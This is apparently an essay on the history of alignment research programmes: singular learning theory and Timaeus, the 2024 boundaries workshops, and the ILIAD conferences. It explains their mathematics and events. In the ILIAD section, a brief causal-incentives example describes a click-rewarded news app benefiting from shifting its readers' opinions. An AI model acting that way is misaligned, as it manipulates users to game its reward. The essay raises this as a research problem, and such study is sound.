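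The learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast the set of nearly perfect settings shrinks as one demands more accuracy. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. In the definition printed in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), λ is the exponent that makes this formula hold for small ε:

> V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

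Here c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity.

For the regular model, the settings with w₁² + w₂² below ε fill a disc of area πε. So λ is 1, half the number of parameters, and m is 1.

Both of the network's weights are restricted to values between −1 and 1. The loss is below ε when the absolute value of the weights' product is below √ε. In the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, every w₂ qualifies if w₁ is below √ε. For larger w₁, only values of w₂ up to √ε/w₁ qualify. Integrating and adding the four quarters gives an area of 4√ε + 2√ε·log(1/ε). The second term dominates when ε is small, so λ is 1/2 and m is 2.

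At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003, while the region around the cross has an area of about 0.22. Dividing ε by 100 makes the disc's area 100 times smaller, but makes the area around the cross only about 7 times smaller.

Murfet gave a simpler rule in an interview with the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan, *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024). If the loss near a minimum looks like a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. If a model has ten parameters and two free directions, the loss has eight squares and λ is 4. But the rule fails at the centre of the cross, where w₁²w₂² has no plain squared terms. Counting them would give zero, as if the loss were flat there. Carroll uses that kind of failure in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* to explain why the theory needs the definition by volume.

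### Why a learner would prefer a small λ

A Bayesian learner starts with some probability on every setting of the parameters and shifts it towards settings that predict the data well. After n examples, a setting whose average loss is ε worse than the best has lost a factor of about e^(−nε) relative to it. Only settings within roughly 1/n of the best keep much probability, and their volume is about n^(−λ). Multiply this by how well the best setting fits the data, take the negative logarithm, and the result is the free energy of that region:

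> free energy ≈ n × training loss + λ log n

The learner puts most of its probability on the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A but a λ that is 5 higher. At 1,000 examples, B's lower loss reduces its free energy by 10 relative to A's, but its higher λ adds about 35, so most of the probability is on A. At 10,000 examples, the reduction is 100 and the increase is 46, so most of it is on B. The switch comes at about 4,200 examples, and in a large enough system it is abrupt. Researchers call it a phase transition, by analogy with freezing or boiling.

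The approximation leaves out smaller terms. Murfet told Filan that one of them, which depends on the learner's starting probabilities, was not negligible at the sample sizes in his group's experiments.

Researchers hope that networks acquire some of their internal structure in such jumps, because they could then estimate λ during training and notice when something new had formed, even if the loss curve looked smooth. They might eventually catch a dangerous capability or a bad goal while it was forming. Murfet compares this with developmental biology, in which biologists study an animal by watching it grow.

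But the argument has a gap, because the formula describes a Bayesian learner that receives more and more data, whereas engineers train a network by repeatedly adjusting a single setting of its weights. In 2024 Murfet still described the step from Bayesian learning to this kind of training as a guess to test by experiment, and said it had no rigorous justification.

Few alignment researchers could have learned all this on their own. Calculating λ for anything beyond simple examples takes a lot of algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations. When Murfet first took up the theory, most of the people working on it were Watanabe's students and collaborators in Japan. Even Murfet, a geometer by training, put Watanabe's book away at first because he could not believe geometry was useful for statistics.

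The tutorials reached people outside the group. Filan had heard several people mention the theory and took a week off to listen. He later told Hoogland in *38.2 - Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (Filan, 2024) that he had attended only the lectures and skipped the second week. His long interview with Murfet came out the spring after the tutorials. Its questions are so detailed that Filan probably needed some preparation of this kind, though he might have got it from reading.

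### What was already in place

The most important introduction happened by email, some time before the summit, when Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to Murfet to ask what singular learning theory could contribute to alignment. Murfet overlooked the first message. When he did answer, he said he thought the theory was no use for alignment. He could follow Vanessa Kosoy's and Scott Garrabrant's alignment work, but it seemed far from statistics.

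Murfet changed his mind gradually as he read more about alignment, came to expect rapid progress in AI, and talked a lot with Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a former master's student who cared about the problem. By the middle of 2023 he had outlined how phase transitions might help explain the way structure develops in networks.

The teaching material also predates the summit. *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (Carroll, 2023), a written course on the subject, began on 16 June, three days before the tutorials opened, and drew on an earlier thesis about phase transitions in neural networks. The organisers had also chosen the second week's problem before the summit. It was a toy model of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The model is small enough for researchers to study in detail how the network does this.

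At most, the summit gave the central people a reason to turn an informal exchange into a programme that others could join. It did not bring them together or supply their first research problem.

### Four meetings in six months

That programme appeared in July under the name developmental interpretability. Gietelink Oldenziel, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and some of Murfet's students had worked with Murfet to develop his ideas. They listed ways the plan could fail and announced a second conference for November.

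Timaeus dates the start of its planning to June 2023, the month the summit opened. The summit may have prompted the founding, but the founders may equally have organised the summit because they already had an organisation in mind.

The first money for Timaeus came in August. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, four people who distribute donations through that platform gave about $143,000. One of them was Evan Hubinger, who had supervised Hoogland at MATS, so their connection probably owed nothing to the summit. The proposal on Manifund's site named Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden as the core team.

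In September the group held a four-day workshop with collaborators at the University of Amsterdam, and in October it held a hackathon in Melbourne. The hackathon produced the clearest research result of any of these events. Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob, who were not on Timaeus's staff, studied networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Hoogland told Filan that the learning coefficient rose cleanly with the size of the task a network had to memorise. Panickssery and Vaintrob had taken up a problem that others had posed, and the founders then used their result as evidence.

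Timaeus announced itself in late October as a "remote-first" organisation. Its people would work together through online seminars and a chat server, and meet regularly at workshops and conferences. Hoogland, van Wingerden and Gietelink Oldenziel formed the core staff, while Murfet stayed at his university. In the comments on the announcement, Murfet asked for advice from people who had run distributed research groups. He had supervised many students but called building a scientific institution "a next-level problem".

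One reader there asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur in networks larger than toy models. Someone replying for the group distinguished transitions in a Bayesian learner's probabilities from sudden drops in the loss during training. They conceded that nobody had yet established that the first kind occurs in larger networks, but said the group was reasonably confident that it does.

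The November conference in Oxford lasted a week and brought in academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. Two further days introduced senior researchers to long-term open problems. The summit modestly helped the conference by providing more than 20 hours of recorded lectures. *Apply now for the 2023 Developmental Interpretability...* (2023) suggested that applicants watch several as preparation.

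Murfet traces another idea to a meeting in Wytham, near Oxford, that Gietelink Oldenziel, van Wingerden and Hoogland organised. Murfet and his student Will Troiani began to think about error correction while talking there with specialists in linear logic, a system that tracks how proofs use their assumptions. A short program is of little use if the slightest fault in running it spoils the result. They showed that, in one setting with noisy programs, a Bayesian learner will sometimes accept a longer program because it tolerates errors better. In April 2025 they published a paper connecting programs with singularities. The meeting gave them an idea and people to try it on, but it did not create a new partnership, because they already worked together.

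### The first papers

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, August 2023) introduced a way to estimate λ around the parameter setting a network reaches in training. For most networks λ cannot be calculated exactly, so the method samples nearby settings and measures how much worse they perform. The published version combines the August paper with a later one, and two of its five authors list Timaeus as their affiliation, which makes the original work look more like a product of Timaeus than it was.

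In October Chen and colleagues followed with *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). In one case, where small networks had to represent six features in two dimensions, every sudden change they observed during training led to a lower loss and a higher learning coefficient. This is what one would expect if each change also corresponded to a phase transition for a Bayesian learner, as long as the smaller terms in the free energy don't matter much.

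Timaeus acknowledged in February 2024 that the researchers had finished most or all of both papers before the October launch. The superposition paper can't simply be credited to the summit either, because the organisers had picked its subject in advance. Discussion in the second week may have improved it, but the published accounts don't describe how.

The first substantial result after Timaeus was founded came early in 2024. Hoogland and colleagues tracked λ through the training of a language model with three million parameters and found several distinct stages, most of them barely visible in the loss. Because the changes were not always fast, the group started to call them "developmental stages" instead of phase transitions. This was a concession, since its founding plan had centred on sudden transitions.

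### How much the summit caused

MIRI used workshops to look for staff, whereas the team that formed to run the 2023 summit became the staff of Timaeus. This makes a selection effect unusually hard to rule out, because the people most likely to found an organisation were the ones who ran the summit.

In its founding announcement, Timaeus named a statistician, a mathematician, a mathematical physicist and a neuroscientist among its collaborators but didn't say how it had met them. Wei had spoken at the summit but had already worked with Murfet before it. An attendance list or a few first-hand accounts of who met whom would be better evidence than the dates of whether the summit brought them together.

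The summit was probably still useful. It gave the organisers a deadline and an audience, and left them with a set of lectures for newcomers. Without it, Murfet and Gietelink Oldenziel would very likely have continued their collaboration, though perhaps more slowly and with fewer people. The later meetings, above all the Melbourne hackathon, have a better claim to have produced new research. The lectures taught a difficult theory to people who needed it, but learning a theory does not by itself give people the tacit standards for judging which questions about it are worth asking.

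### Timaeus up to 2026

By early 2025 Timaeus had grown from four people to eight, with about $2.5 million for the year, and could estimate learning coefficients in models with billions of parameters. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applied the measure to separate parts of a small language model, which helped identify a mechanism the model uses to match nested brackets. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) explains the local learning coefficient as a measure of a network's effective complexity, so the idea has spread beyond the group. Applications to safety came later. Timaeus wrote in its review of 2024 that, until recently, it had needed to check the science and make the methods work on larger models first.

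In late 2024, Hoogland still called events a key part of Timaeus's outreach and mentioned ILIAD, where singular learning theory was one of several subjects. In a hiring notice for jobs starting in April 2025, Timaeus offered remote work but said it would probably settle in Berkeley or London within six months. In June 2026 its leaders helped found Resolution. They included Murfet, who had given up a tenured post to direct Timaeus's research. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that summer that Resolution had secured office space and was approaching 30 staff. Timaeus had relied on remote work and regular meetings during its early growth, but its leaders were looking for a shared office more than a year before Resolution gave them one.

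## The two boundaries workshops of 2024

The two boundaries workshops of 2024 were about a concept much less developed than singular learning theory, which was an established branch of mathematics before alignment researchers took it up. Andrew Critch had proposed a definition of a boundary in 2022, and a few people hoped to use it to say what it means for an AI system to leave humans unharmed. In February 2024, thirteen people met in Austin, Texas, to decide what to do with the idea. In April, a mostly different group met in Berkeley to turn it into mathematics. These are the best-documented invited workshops in the field since MIRI's, because the organisers wrote candidly about what went wrong and participants published several of their drafts.

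### What a boundary is

Critch uses "boundary" to mean an approximate separation of causes and effects between two regions, in physical space or in something more abstract, such as a computer network. Chris Lakin, who later organised the workshops, collected examples on a topic page, *Boundaries / Membranes* (2023), including a cell membrane, a person's skin, a firewall and a national border. Arbitrary rules and social norms don't count as boundaries.

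Critch's formal definition divides the complete state of the world at each time step t into four parts:

- V, the viscera, is the interior of the living system.
- A, the active boundary, is the part of the boundary that the interior mostly controls. It corresponds to actions.
- P, the passive boundary, is the part that the environment mostly controls. It corresponds to perceptions.
- E, the environment, is everything else.

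If the separation were perfect, the environment would affect the interior only through the boundary, and the interior would affect the environment only through the boundary. Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leakage in each direction:

> infiltration = Agg I( V<sub>t+1</sub>, A<sub>t+1</sub> ; E<sub>t</sub> | V<sub>t</sub>, A<sub>t</sub>, P<sub>t</sub> )
>
> exfiltration = Agg I( P<sub>t+1</sub>, E<sub>t+1</sub> ; V<sub>t</sub> | A<sub>t</sub>, P<sub>t</sub>, E<sub>t</sub> )

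I(X ; Y | Z) is the conditional mutual information, which is how much you would learn about X from Y if you already knew Z. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. "Agg" combines the values from all the time steps, for example by averaging them or taking the largest.

For example, a bacterium's receptors could be its passive boundary and its pumps its active boundary. When sugar in the water binds to a receptor, the cell's chemistry changes, but this is not infiltration, because once you know the receptor's state, you learn nothing more about what happens inside by also knowing about the sugar.

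Now suppose that the water contains a toxin half the time, at random, and that no receptor responds to it. If the membrane always keeps the toxin out, infiltration is zero. If the toxin always gets in and visibly damages the interior, infiltration is one bit per step, the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the toxin gets in one time in ten when present, it damages the interior in 5 per cent of all steps. Infiltration is then h(0.05) − ½h(0.1), or about 0.05 bits per step, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). Because infiltration measures only information, a harmless dye that leaked in as often and left as clear a trace would get the same score.

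Critch's definition of a living system also requires the interior and the boundary together to make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going. Critch models these decisions with a rule that predicts the next interior state and action from the current interior and boundary alone. The rule can be perfectly accurate only if infiltration is zero. It also lets Critch distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. Two single-celled organisms that exchange DNA cross each other's boundaries without violating them, because each opens its membrane by its own decision rule and continues to function by that rule afterwards.

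### Four difficulties

One of several objections to the definition came from a reader of Lakin's posts, who pointed out that knowing an attacker can reach you only through your senses helps little, because an attacker can do a great deal that way. A persuasive lie enters through the ears, which belong to the passive boundary, so it adds nothing to infiltration as the definition measures it. Lakin agreed. The omission matters because Lakin's own examples of boundaries include a mind that has to resist manipulation. Critch's decision rules might deal with such cases, but the leakage formula alone does not.

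Abram Demski objected that boundaries of this kind cannot follow things that move. If a model divides space into small regions and a grasshopper may hop left or right, no fixed set of regions contains all of the grasshopper and nothing else in both cases. Another researcher replied that the objection applies only to boundaries drawn in a fixed causal diagram, and that a definition based on statistical independence could still work. Demski later added a similar qualification to the title of his post.

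Another difficulty is that the amount of leakage depends on which histories of the world one considers and how likely one takes each to be. A pattern drifting through an otherwise empty simulated world looks well separated from its surroundings because nothing happens to it. To learn whether it really has a boundary, it would help to see what happens when something hits it. The critic who made this point concluded that the definition should start from a causal model, which specifies what would happen under different interventions.

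Leakage is also hard to measure. Critch's variables describe the world in full detail, and nobody can estimate conditional mutual information for anything that large. The same problem arises even in a simulation. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) tests a related idea of Karl Friston's on simulated chemical spots that divide like cells, and takes the net flow of two chemicals across a spot's edge as the boundary. Because such estimates get much worse as the number of variables grows, the test had to use summaries of the inside and the outside instead of the full state of the simulation. Any leakage it found between the summaries would be real, but finding none would not prove that the full states were separate.

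### What Dalrymple wanted it for

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, wanted to use boundaries to write formal prohibitions on doing harm and on disrespecting people's autonomy. Most proposals for aligning AI require the system to learn what people want. A prohibition on crossing boundaries might require it to learn much less. To respect a bacterium, for example, an AI system would have to leave its membrane intact, which would require no theory of what bacteria prefer.

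In a published exchange before the Austin meeting, Lakin suggested that finding and protecting the important boundaries in the world would achieve much of what "safety" in "AI safety" ought to mean. Dalrymple broadly agreed. Both accepted that this would not be enough, since people also need things like clean air and water, which someone would have to specify separately. Dalrymple was then starting a programme on safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British government research funder, and the programme could have used the results.

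Surgery was the hard case because a patient may want a surgeon to cut through the skin to remove a tumour, and an AI system that protected every boundary would stop the operation. Critch hoped to define "boundary protocols", rules for when a crossing is acceptable. Dalrymple thought that, if this worked, it would be strictly better than simply prohibiting crossings, but he did not see how to do the mathematics and hoped that Critch and others at the workshop would write down some ideas.

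### Austin, February 2024

Lakin (2023) published the call for participants, *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety*, in November 2023. Lakin asked for a formal account of boundary protocols and for a version of Critch's definition that did not depend on physical time. Scott Garrabrant in particular wanted to remove the single clock that the definition assumes. Lakin also asked which fields already had theories of such boundaries and which experiments could start soon. The workshop was meant to produce a set of promising research directions and projects.

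Lakin was an independent researcher with a private donor. The co-organiser, Evan Miyazono, was a physicist who had just founded Atlas Computing, an organisation meant to develop Dalrymple's wider plan for AI safety. Dalrymple had been on Miyazono's team at Protocol Labs, a technology company.

The workshop ran from 10 to 12 February. Lakin afterwards listed thirteen participants: Dalrymple, Critch, Garrabrant, Demski, Miyazono, Lakin, Tushant Jha, Allison Duettmann, Alex Zhu, Jeff Beck, Adam Goldstein, Manuel Baltieri and Lisa Thiergart. Six of them had already agreed to come when Lakin first published the call, and a later version added Duettmann and Zhu. The money came from the Foresight Institute (a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies), the donor Blake Borgeson and the Long-Term Future Fund.

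The organisers had thought about how work would continue after the workshop. In an earlier wording of the call, posted under the screen name Chipmonk (2023), Lakin described the worst outcome of a workshop as "a bunch of promised follow-ups that result in nothing". Lakin's plan, posted on Manifund, was to pair "chefs", who had thought about boundaries for a long time, with "cooks", who had time to carry out a project. A fund of $40,000 would pay four cooks for a month each so they could start at once.

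Lakin dropped this plan before the workshop took place. By 13 January, a month beforehand, Lakin had noticed that the invitees all seemed to have research funding already, and now preferred to raise money for a second, larger workshop, which Dalrymple had asked for. Scott Alexander's grants programme then gave $40,000 for boundaries projects and workshops.

The January date means that the Berkeley workshop was not a result of the Austin meeting. The Austin meeting's results are hard to find. Participants gained a better sense of what they might want boundaries for, and the organisers learned that they should have set aside much more time for writing. Nobody is known to have published a formal definition of a boundary protocol, or a version of Critch's definition without a clock, as a result of the three-day meeting.

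### Berkeley, April 2024

For the Mathematical Boundaries Workshop, Lakin, Miyazono and Baltieri invited people with stronger mathematical backgrounds, whom they expected to respond to vague ideas with formal definitions. Many were category theorists. Category theory studies mathematical objects through the maps between them, and researchers who apply it to other subjects use it to describe how smaller systems combine into larger ones. The aim was to choose a model concrete enough to be useful.

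Working sessions ran from Thursday to Sunday. The plan for each day was a talk and a breakout session before lunch, then another breakout and a long discussion. The schedule changed on Thursday morning because people wanted to keep discussing Martin Biehl's talk, so the breakouts moved to the afternoon. One group tried to describe things by the larger wholes they take part in, rather than building them up from their parts as is usual. The other looked for a way to track gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid in simulations such as Conway's Game of Life. A glider is a good test for any theory of boundaries because it persists while the cells that make it up keep changing.

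On Friday morning Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on the good regulator theorem from control theory, and the group agreed to spend the rest of the workshop on related ideas. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. On this view, a thermostat must somehow mirror how the room behaves. The subject suited the workshop because a living cell also regulates itself, keeping its salt, acidity and so on within a range where it survives.

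That afternoon one group worked on Ashby's law of requisite variety, an older result that limits how well a regulator with few responses can do. Suppose a regulator has three possible responses and faces twelve possible disturbances, and no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. Then each outcome can arise from at most three disturbances, so the regulator can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below four. The group looked for a more general version, and Biehl wrote up the idea.

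Another group went through Virgo's talk slowly and listed every important word and symbol in it. Sophie Libkind wrote in Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) that Virgo had been thinking of ordinary sets and functions, but each listener had been silently translating the symbols into a different branch of mathematics. This explained why their conversations had been so "fraught and halting". Libkind had come to argue about what "boundary" meant but ended up negotiating over "system" and "dynamics".

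The group proposed a common vocabulary based on a theory of systems by David Jaz Myers, another participant. It defines an interface, a system with a given interface, and an interaction that joins several systems into a larger one. But after two days the group had still not defined some ideas that Virgo's talk needed, including time and "part of a system". Critch's definition calls a living system a part of the world, so it also depended on the meaning of "part". Libkind concluded that the organisers of any later workshop should fix such terms beforehand, and that participants should change them only for a very good reason.

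The organisers set Saturday aside mainly for writing, as they had learned to do from Austin. MIRI had reached the same conclusion in 2013. A small group also discussed systems whose next state is not fully determined, which led to another blog post. On Sunday some participants left, a few guests arrived, and people talked about whatever they liked. Miyazono posted links to the drafts online before reading them, so they appeared quickly, but nobody had selected or checked them.

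### What the organisers thought went wrong

Fewer people attended both workshops than the organisers had intended, because many from Austin were not available in April. Baltieri and the two original organisers provided some continuity, but most of the mathematicians had not heard the February discussions about what the concept was for. The change of topic on Friday widened this gap. A group that included Critch and Dalrymple might have asked sooner how regulator theorems would help forbid an AI system from harming people.

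Dalrymple had hoped to come but could not, so most of the moderating fell to Miyazono, who had not expected it. Miyazono had assumed that someone who didn't know enough mathematics to contribute could still make proposals for the others to improve. But other people were much better at seeing where the group agreed, and Baltieri and Brendan Fong of the Topos Institute took over.

A prepared moderator can help a workshop succeed, as an earlier meeting shows. The Topos Institute had brought together 24 researchers, mainly from applied category theory and AI safety. In *What made the FRA workshop structure successful?*, Di Lavore and Román (2023) judged the workshop a success. The first reason they gave was the experts who ran it, one of whom directed and moderated the sessions while another handled the logistics.

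Mixing fields may also have slowed the Berkeley group down. In March 2024 Atlas Computing had paid for Topos researchers to visit Oxford's computer science department, according to LocalCharts' *Systems Theory and Systems Practice Discussions* (2024). Topos Institute's *A Retrospective on the Oxford–Topos Meeting* (2024) reports that the meeting made good progress on open problems in categorical systems theory. The visitors and hosts mostly shared a mathematical language, so they could begin with the problems. People in Berkeley spent much of Friday discovering that they had no common mathematical language. This was useful to learn in a field that lacks agreed definitions, but it was far from the model of boundaries that the organisers wanted.

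It was also hard to find a place for a third workshop. Miyazono considered attaching it to a conference that most participants would attend anyway. But about 40 per cent seemed likely to go only to applied category theory conferences, another 40 per cent only to conferences on artificial life (the study of lifelike behaviour in simulations and machines), and the remaining 20 per cent only to cross-field meetings like this one. Miyazono thought the same mixture had made the conversations interesting. An institute could have kept these people in contact without choosing a conference.

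### What became of the drafts

The strongest later result close to the workshop's subject is in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). Conant and Ashby had proved that a good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates, but only for regulators that are not needlessly complicated. Researchers in artificial life had also built many machines that did their tasks with no apparent model. The new theorem covers every good regulator because it defines having a model differently.

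For example, a thermostat might have to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. Each minute the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one if it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 20 degrees or below, turns it off at 24 or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. If temperatures are whole numbers and the system starts with the heater on and the room between 20 and 23, or with the heater off and the room between 21 and 24, it will always stay within these combinations. Virgo and colleagues call this a regulating set, meaning a non-empty set of acceptable states that the system never leaves.

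An observer can now attribute beliefs to the thermostat. While the heater is on, the set allows temperatures from 20 to 23, so the observer takes this range as the thermostat's belief. A minute of heating moves the range to 21–24. If the thermostat then senses 24 or more, only 24 remains possible, and the thermostat turns the heater off. The belief attributed to it when the heater is off is 21–24, which is wider than it needs to be but still includes the true temperature. Under the theorem, an agent may forget information in this way, as long as it never rules out something that is still possible. An agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met.

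The theorem covers the machines that seemed to have no model because the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, and describing it as an agent adds little.

The result is somewhat awkward for the boundaries programme, because Lakin's proposal assumed that an AI system could find the boundaries around people by observing the world, whereas Virgo and colleagues make the observer choose what to treat as the agent and where its boundary lies. Virgo and colleagues also hold that real patterns in a system's behaviour limit which interpretations are possible, so the two views are not completely opposed. But somebody would still have to say which of the possible boundaries an AI system must respect.

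The workshop probably contributed little to the theorem. Libkind's list of ideas that still needed definitions in April 2024 already includes "forward closed" sets, which are sets of states that a system never leaves once it is in them. The 2025 proof relies mainly on these sets, so Virgo seems to have brought the idea to Berkeley. The theorem also builds on papers that Virgo and Biehl published in 2021 and 2023, and it grew partly out of an attempt to simplify one of Friston's arguments. The acknowledgements thank two other researchers for discussions and do not mention the workshop.

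The workshop may have done more for the collaboration. The theorem has two further authors, Baltieri and Matteo Capucci, and the same four had published *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) that March. That paper connects the models of control theory with the kind of beliefs described above, but only for controllers that can observe the whole system they control. The later theorem removes this restriction. Baltieri, Biehl and Virgo all took part in the Berkeley workshop, and Virgo and Biehl discussed some of its questions again on a panel at a later workshop in Kyoto. Four days together could have led to joint papers eleven months later. However, the organisers, who included Baltieri, had chosen guests partly on the basis of earlier contact, so there is a serious possibility that the workshop brought together people who would have collaborated anyway.

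*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) applies the theorem to observers that see only a boundary, not the full state of their environment. This meets the test of outsiders taking up a problem, but the problem came from Conant and Ashby and from Virgo's own research.

The drafts from the workshop itself had less effect. No later paper is known to develop Biehl's generalisation of requisite variety, although Baltieri and colleagues mention Ashby's law as related to the good regulator theorem. Category theorists have worked on general theories of systems that are not fully determined, but it is unclear whether Saturday's discussion influenced that work. Libkind's vocabulary was meant for the next boundaries workshop, but as of late 2026 there is no public record of one.

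The closest later event was *ACT2Infer*, a three-day workshop that Topos Institute held in September 2024. Category theorists met with specialists in active inference, Friston's account of how living things perceive and act, to restate its principles in categorical terms. Libkind's group had tried something similar with Virgo's talk, but Topos had been working towards such meetings for years. Critch had spoken at its 2021 summit on category theory and AI safety, *Finding the Right Abstractions*, so the Berkeley workshop did not introduce those two fields to each other either.

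Lakin reported on Manifund that all but about $10,000 of the $40,000 grant had gone to the Berkeley workshop. Of the money left over, Jha received $4,100 for a project, and Thomas Cederborg received $3,000 to work on definitions of autonomy and boundaries. These two grants were all that remained of the plan to pay people to continue the work. The remaining $3,000 paid for Baltieri to travel from Japan to the first ILIAD conference.

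## The ILIAD conferences, 2024–2026

In November 2023, nine months before the conference that Baltieri flew to, Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott published *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a dialogue about how to strengthen the field. They assumed the research was valuable and discussed whether the field should keep its unusual form or become more like an ordinary academic one, and how it could reach senior researchers elsewhere. Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel announced ILIAD in early June 2024.

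### Reaching people who already have careers

Most worries about misaligned AI concern agents that pursue goals nobody wanted, and existing mathematical theories of agency do little to explain or prevent this. One of the three thought better theories were within reach, mainly because so few people had looked for them. The case for a larger field was that if many people with different expertise looked, a small fraction might find something fundamental.

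Gietelink Oldenziel put more weight on small groups, and argued that much scientific progress comes from "pockets of deep expertise" whose members spend years building up very specialised knowledge. Outsiders find such groups hard to judge, because a group that has solved three parts of a problem and is stuck on the fourth has no answer or product to show, and looks much like a group that is simply wrong. Gietelink Oldenziel guessed that 90 to 95 per cent of academic science and engineering is irrelevant or bad, but offered no evidence. Gietelink Oldenziel recommended betting on a wide range of narrow research programmes, as a venture capitalist would, and looking beyond the young people already in alignment, many of whom, in this view, were repeating existing work.

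They then discussed how they would spend $500,000 and the time of two capable staff. The most developed answer was "Reverse MATS", in which a junior person who knew the alignment literature would work as a research assistant to a senior researcher in another field, such as information theory, and the two would look for a connection between their subjects. Senior people were unlikely to enrol in a training programme, and they could easily miss things that regular readers of LessWrong take for granted. For example, a professor might build a whole research programme on the mistaken assumption that a system rewarded for some result during training necessarily ends up with that result as its goal.

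Another of the three doubted that the plan should centre on junior assistants, and thought senior people mostly needed enough contact with the problems to see how their own expertise applied. Finding those people would take workshops, conferences and personal contacts rather than an open call for applications. Murfet was mentioned as an easy case because he probably already had a related subject and an interest in alignment. That was a little optimistic, since Murfet by his own account first replied that his theory was no use for alignment. Approaching a stranger would be harder still, and no introductory text made a case for research on agency that was respectable enough for an academic to use in justifying a project.

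All this assumed that newcomers should keep AI risk in view. The dialogue described people who had become absorbed in the puzzles of agency without ever connecting them to alignment, and treated such cases as failures. A commenter wanted more such people, partly because stressing particular alignment problems might make everyone think alike, and partly because open-ended study might reveal surprising facts about agency that researchers would otherwise miss. Shannon, Darwin and Faraday had all explored freely before they had their theories. A second commenter compared the field to climate science. A climate scientist may choose a question in the hope of reducing climate change but spends the working day studying how the climate works, and it would be odd for a journal to reject a paper because it didn't help reduce climate change.

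The history is less one-sided than the first commenter suggests. Claude Shannon had a lot of freedom when he developed information theory at Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone company with practical reasons to care how much a noisy line could carry. A conference can offer a similar combination of practical focus and freedom if its organisers choose the theme and let participants choose the sessions, which is roughly what ILIAD's organisers did.

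### Three summers at Lighthaven

All three conferences took place at Lighthaven in Berkeley. The timing of the first was lucky. The organisers announced it on 5 June 2024 and listed Garrabrant, who was still at MIRI, as a speaker. Nine days later MIRI announced that the agent foundations team would leave, and by the time the conference opened, the team had been on its own for about two months.

Nearly all the public information about the conferences' size and format comes from the organisers, in Iliad's call for the 2024 conference, Iliad (2025) on the second, and *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* on the third.

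| | ILIAD, 2024 | ODYSSEY, 2025 | AENEID, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 28 August to 3 September | 25 to 29 August | 3 to 7 August |
| Size | More than 100 | More than 100 | 150 to 200 planned |
| Tickets | Free | Free | Free |
| Travel and lodging | Help according to need | Help according to need, but perhaps not for everyone who asks | Same as 2025 |
| Programme | Five tracks with named leaders, and participants' own sessions | Several tracks, participants' own sessions, and talks on accepted papers | Participants' own sessions |
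| People named in advance | 11 speakers | 16 attendees | None in the announcement |

The organisers called all three events five-day conferences, although the dates they gave for 2024 cover a week. The figure for 2026 comes from a plan made before the event. There is no known public account of AENEID by an attendee, and no known attendance count.

Everyone had to apply, and the organisers encouraged anyone interested in mathematical approaches to alignment to do so. They are not known to have published how they chose participants or how many applicants they turned away, so outsiders cannot estimate how selective they were. The free tickets mattered to people without an employer, such as Demski, who was asking for small donations that summer. In 2024, 60 per cent of participants could stay on site at Lighthaven, in shared rooms.

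It is less clear who paid for ILIAD. Open Philanthropy lists a grant to Epistea, a Czech nonprofit, for an "AI Safety Conference". That could be ILIAD, but the title is too general to be sure. Lakin's boundaries grant did make a small contribution by paying for Baltieri's travel.

The 2024 tracks covered a wide range of subjects. Jesse Hoogland led one on singular learning theory, the subject of the summit that Gietelink Oldenziel had helped bring about the year before, and Daniel Hermann led one on agent foundations. Paul Riechers led the track on computational mechanics, which studies how much of a system's past one must remember to predict its future as well as possible. Suppose a source emits 0s and 1s, never emits two 1s in a row, and otherwise chooses at random. After a 1 the next symbol is certainly 0, and after a 0 it could be either, so one needs to remember only the last symbol,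 however long the record. The physicist James Crutchfield pioneered this kind of analysis, and Riechers and Adam Shai founded Simplex to apply it to neural networks.

Tom Everitt's track, on causal incentives, used diagrams of cause and effect to work out which things an agent could benefit from controlling. For example, a news app rewarded for clicks affects its readers' opinions, which affect what they click on. The app can therefore benefit from changing those opinions, even if its designers only wanted it to find good articles. In the remaining track, John Wentworth asked how all these approaches fit together.

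The organisers called the theme "ecumenical" and said the aim was to find the "True Names" of alignment, the field's term for definitions exact enough to keep their meaning when a powerful system optimises for them. By 2025 the advertised topics also included debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can tell which is right, and scalable oversight, the wider problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Researchers at AI companies work on both, so the series was moving closer to mainstream safety research.

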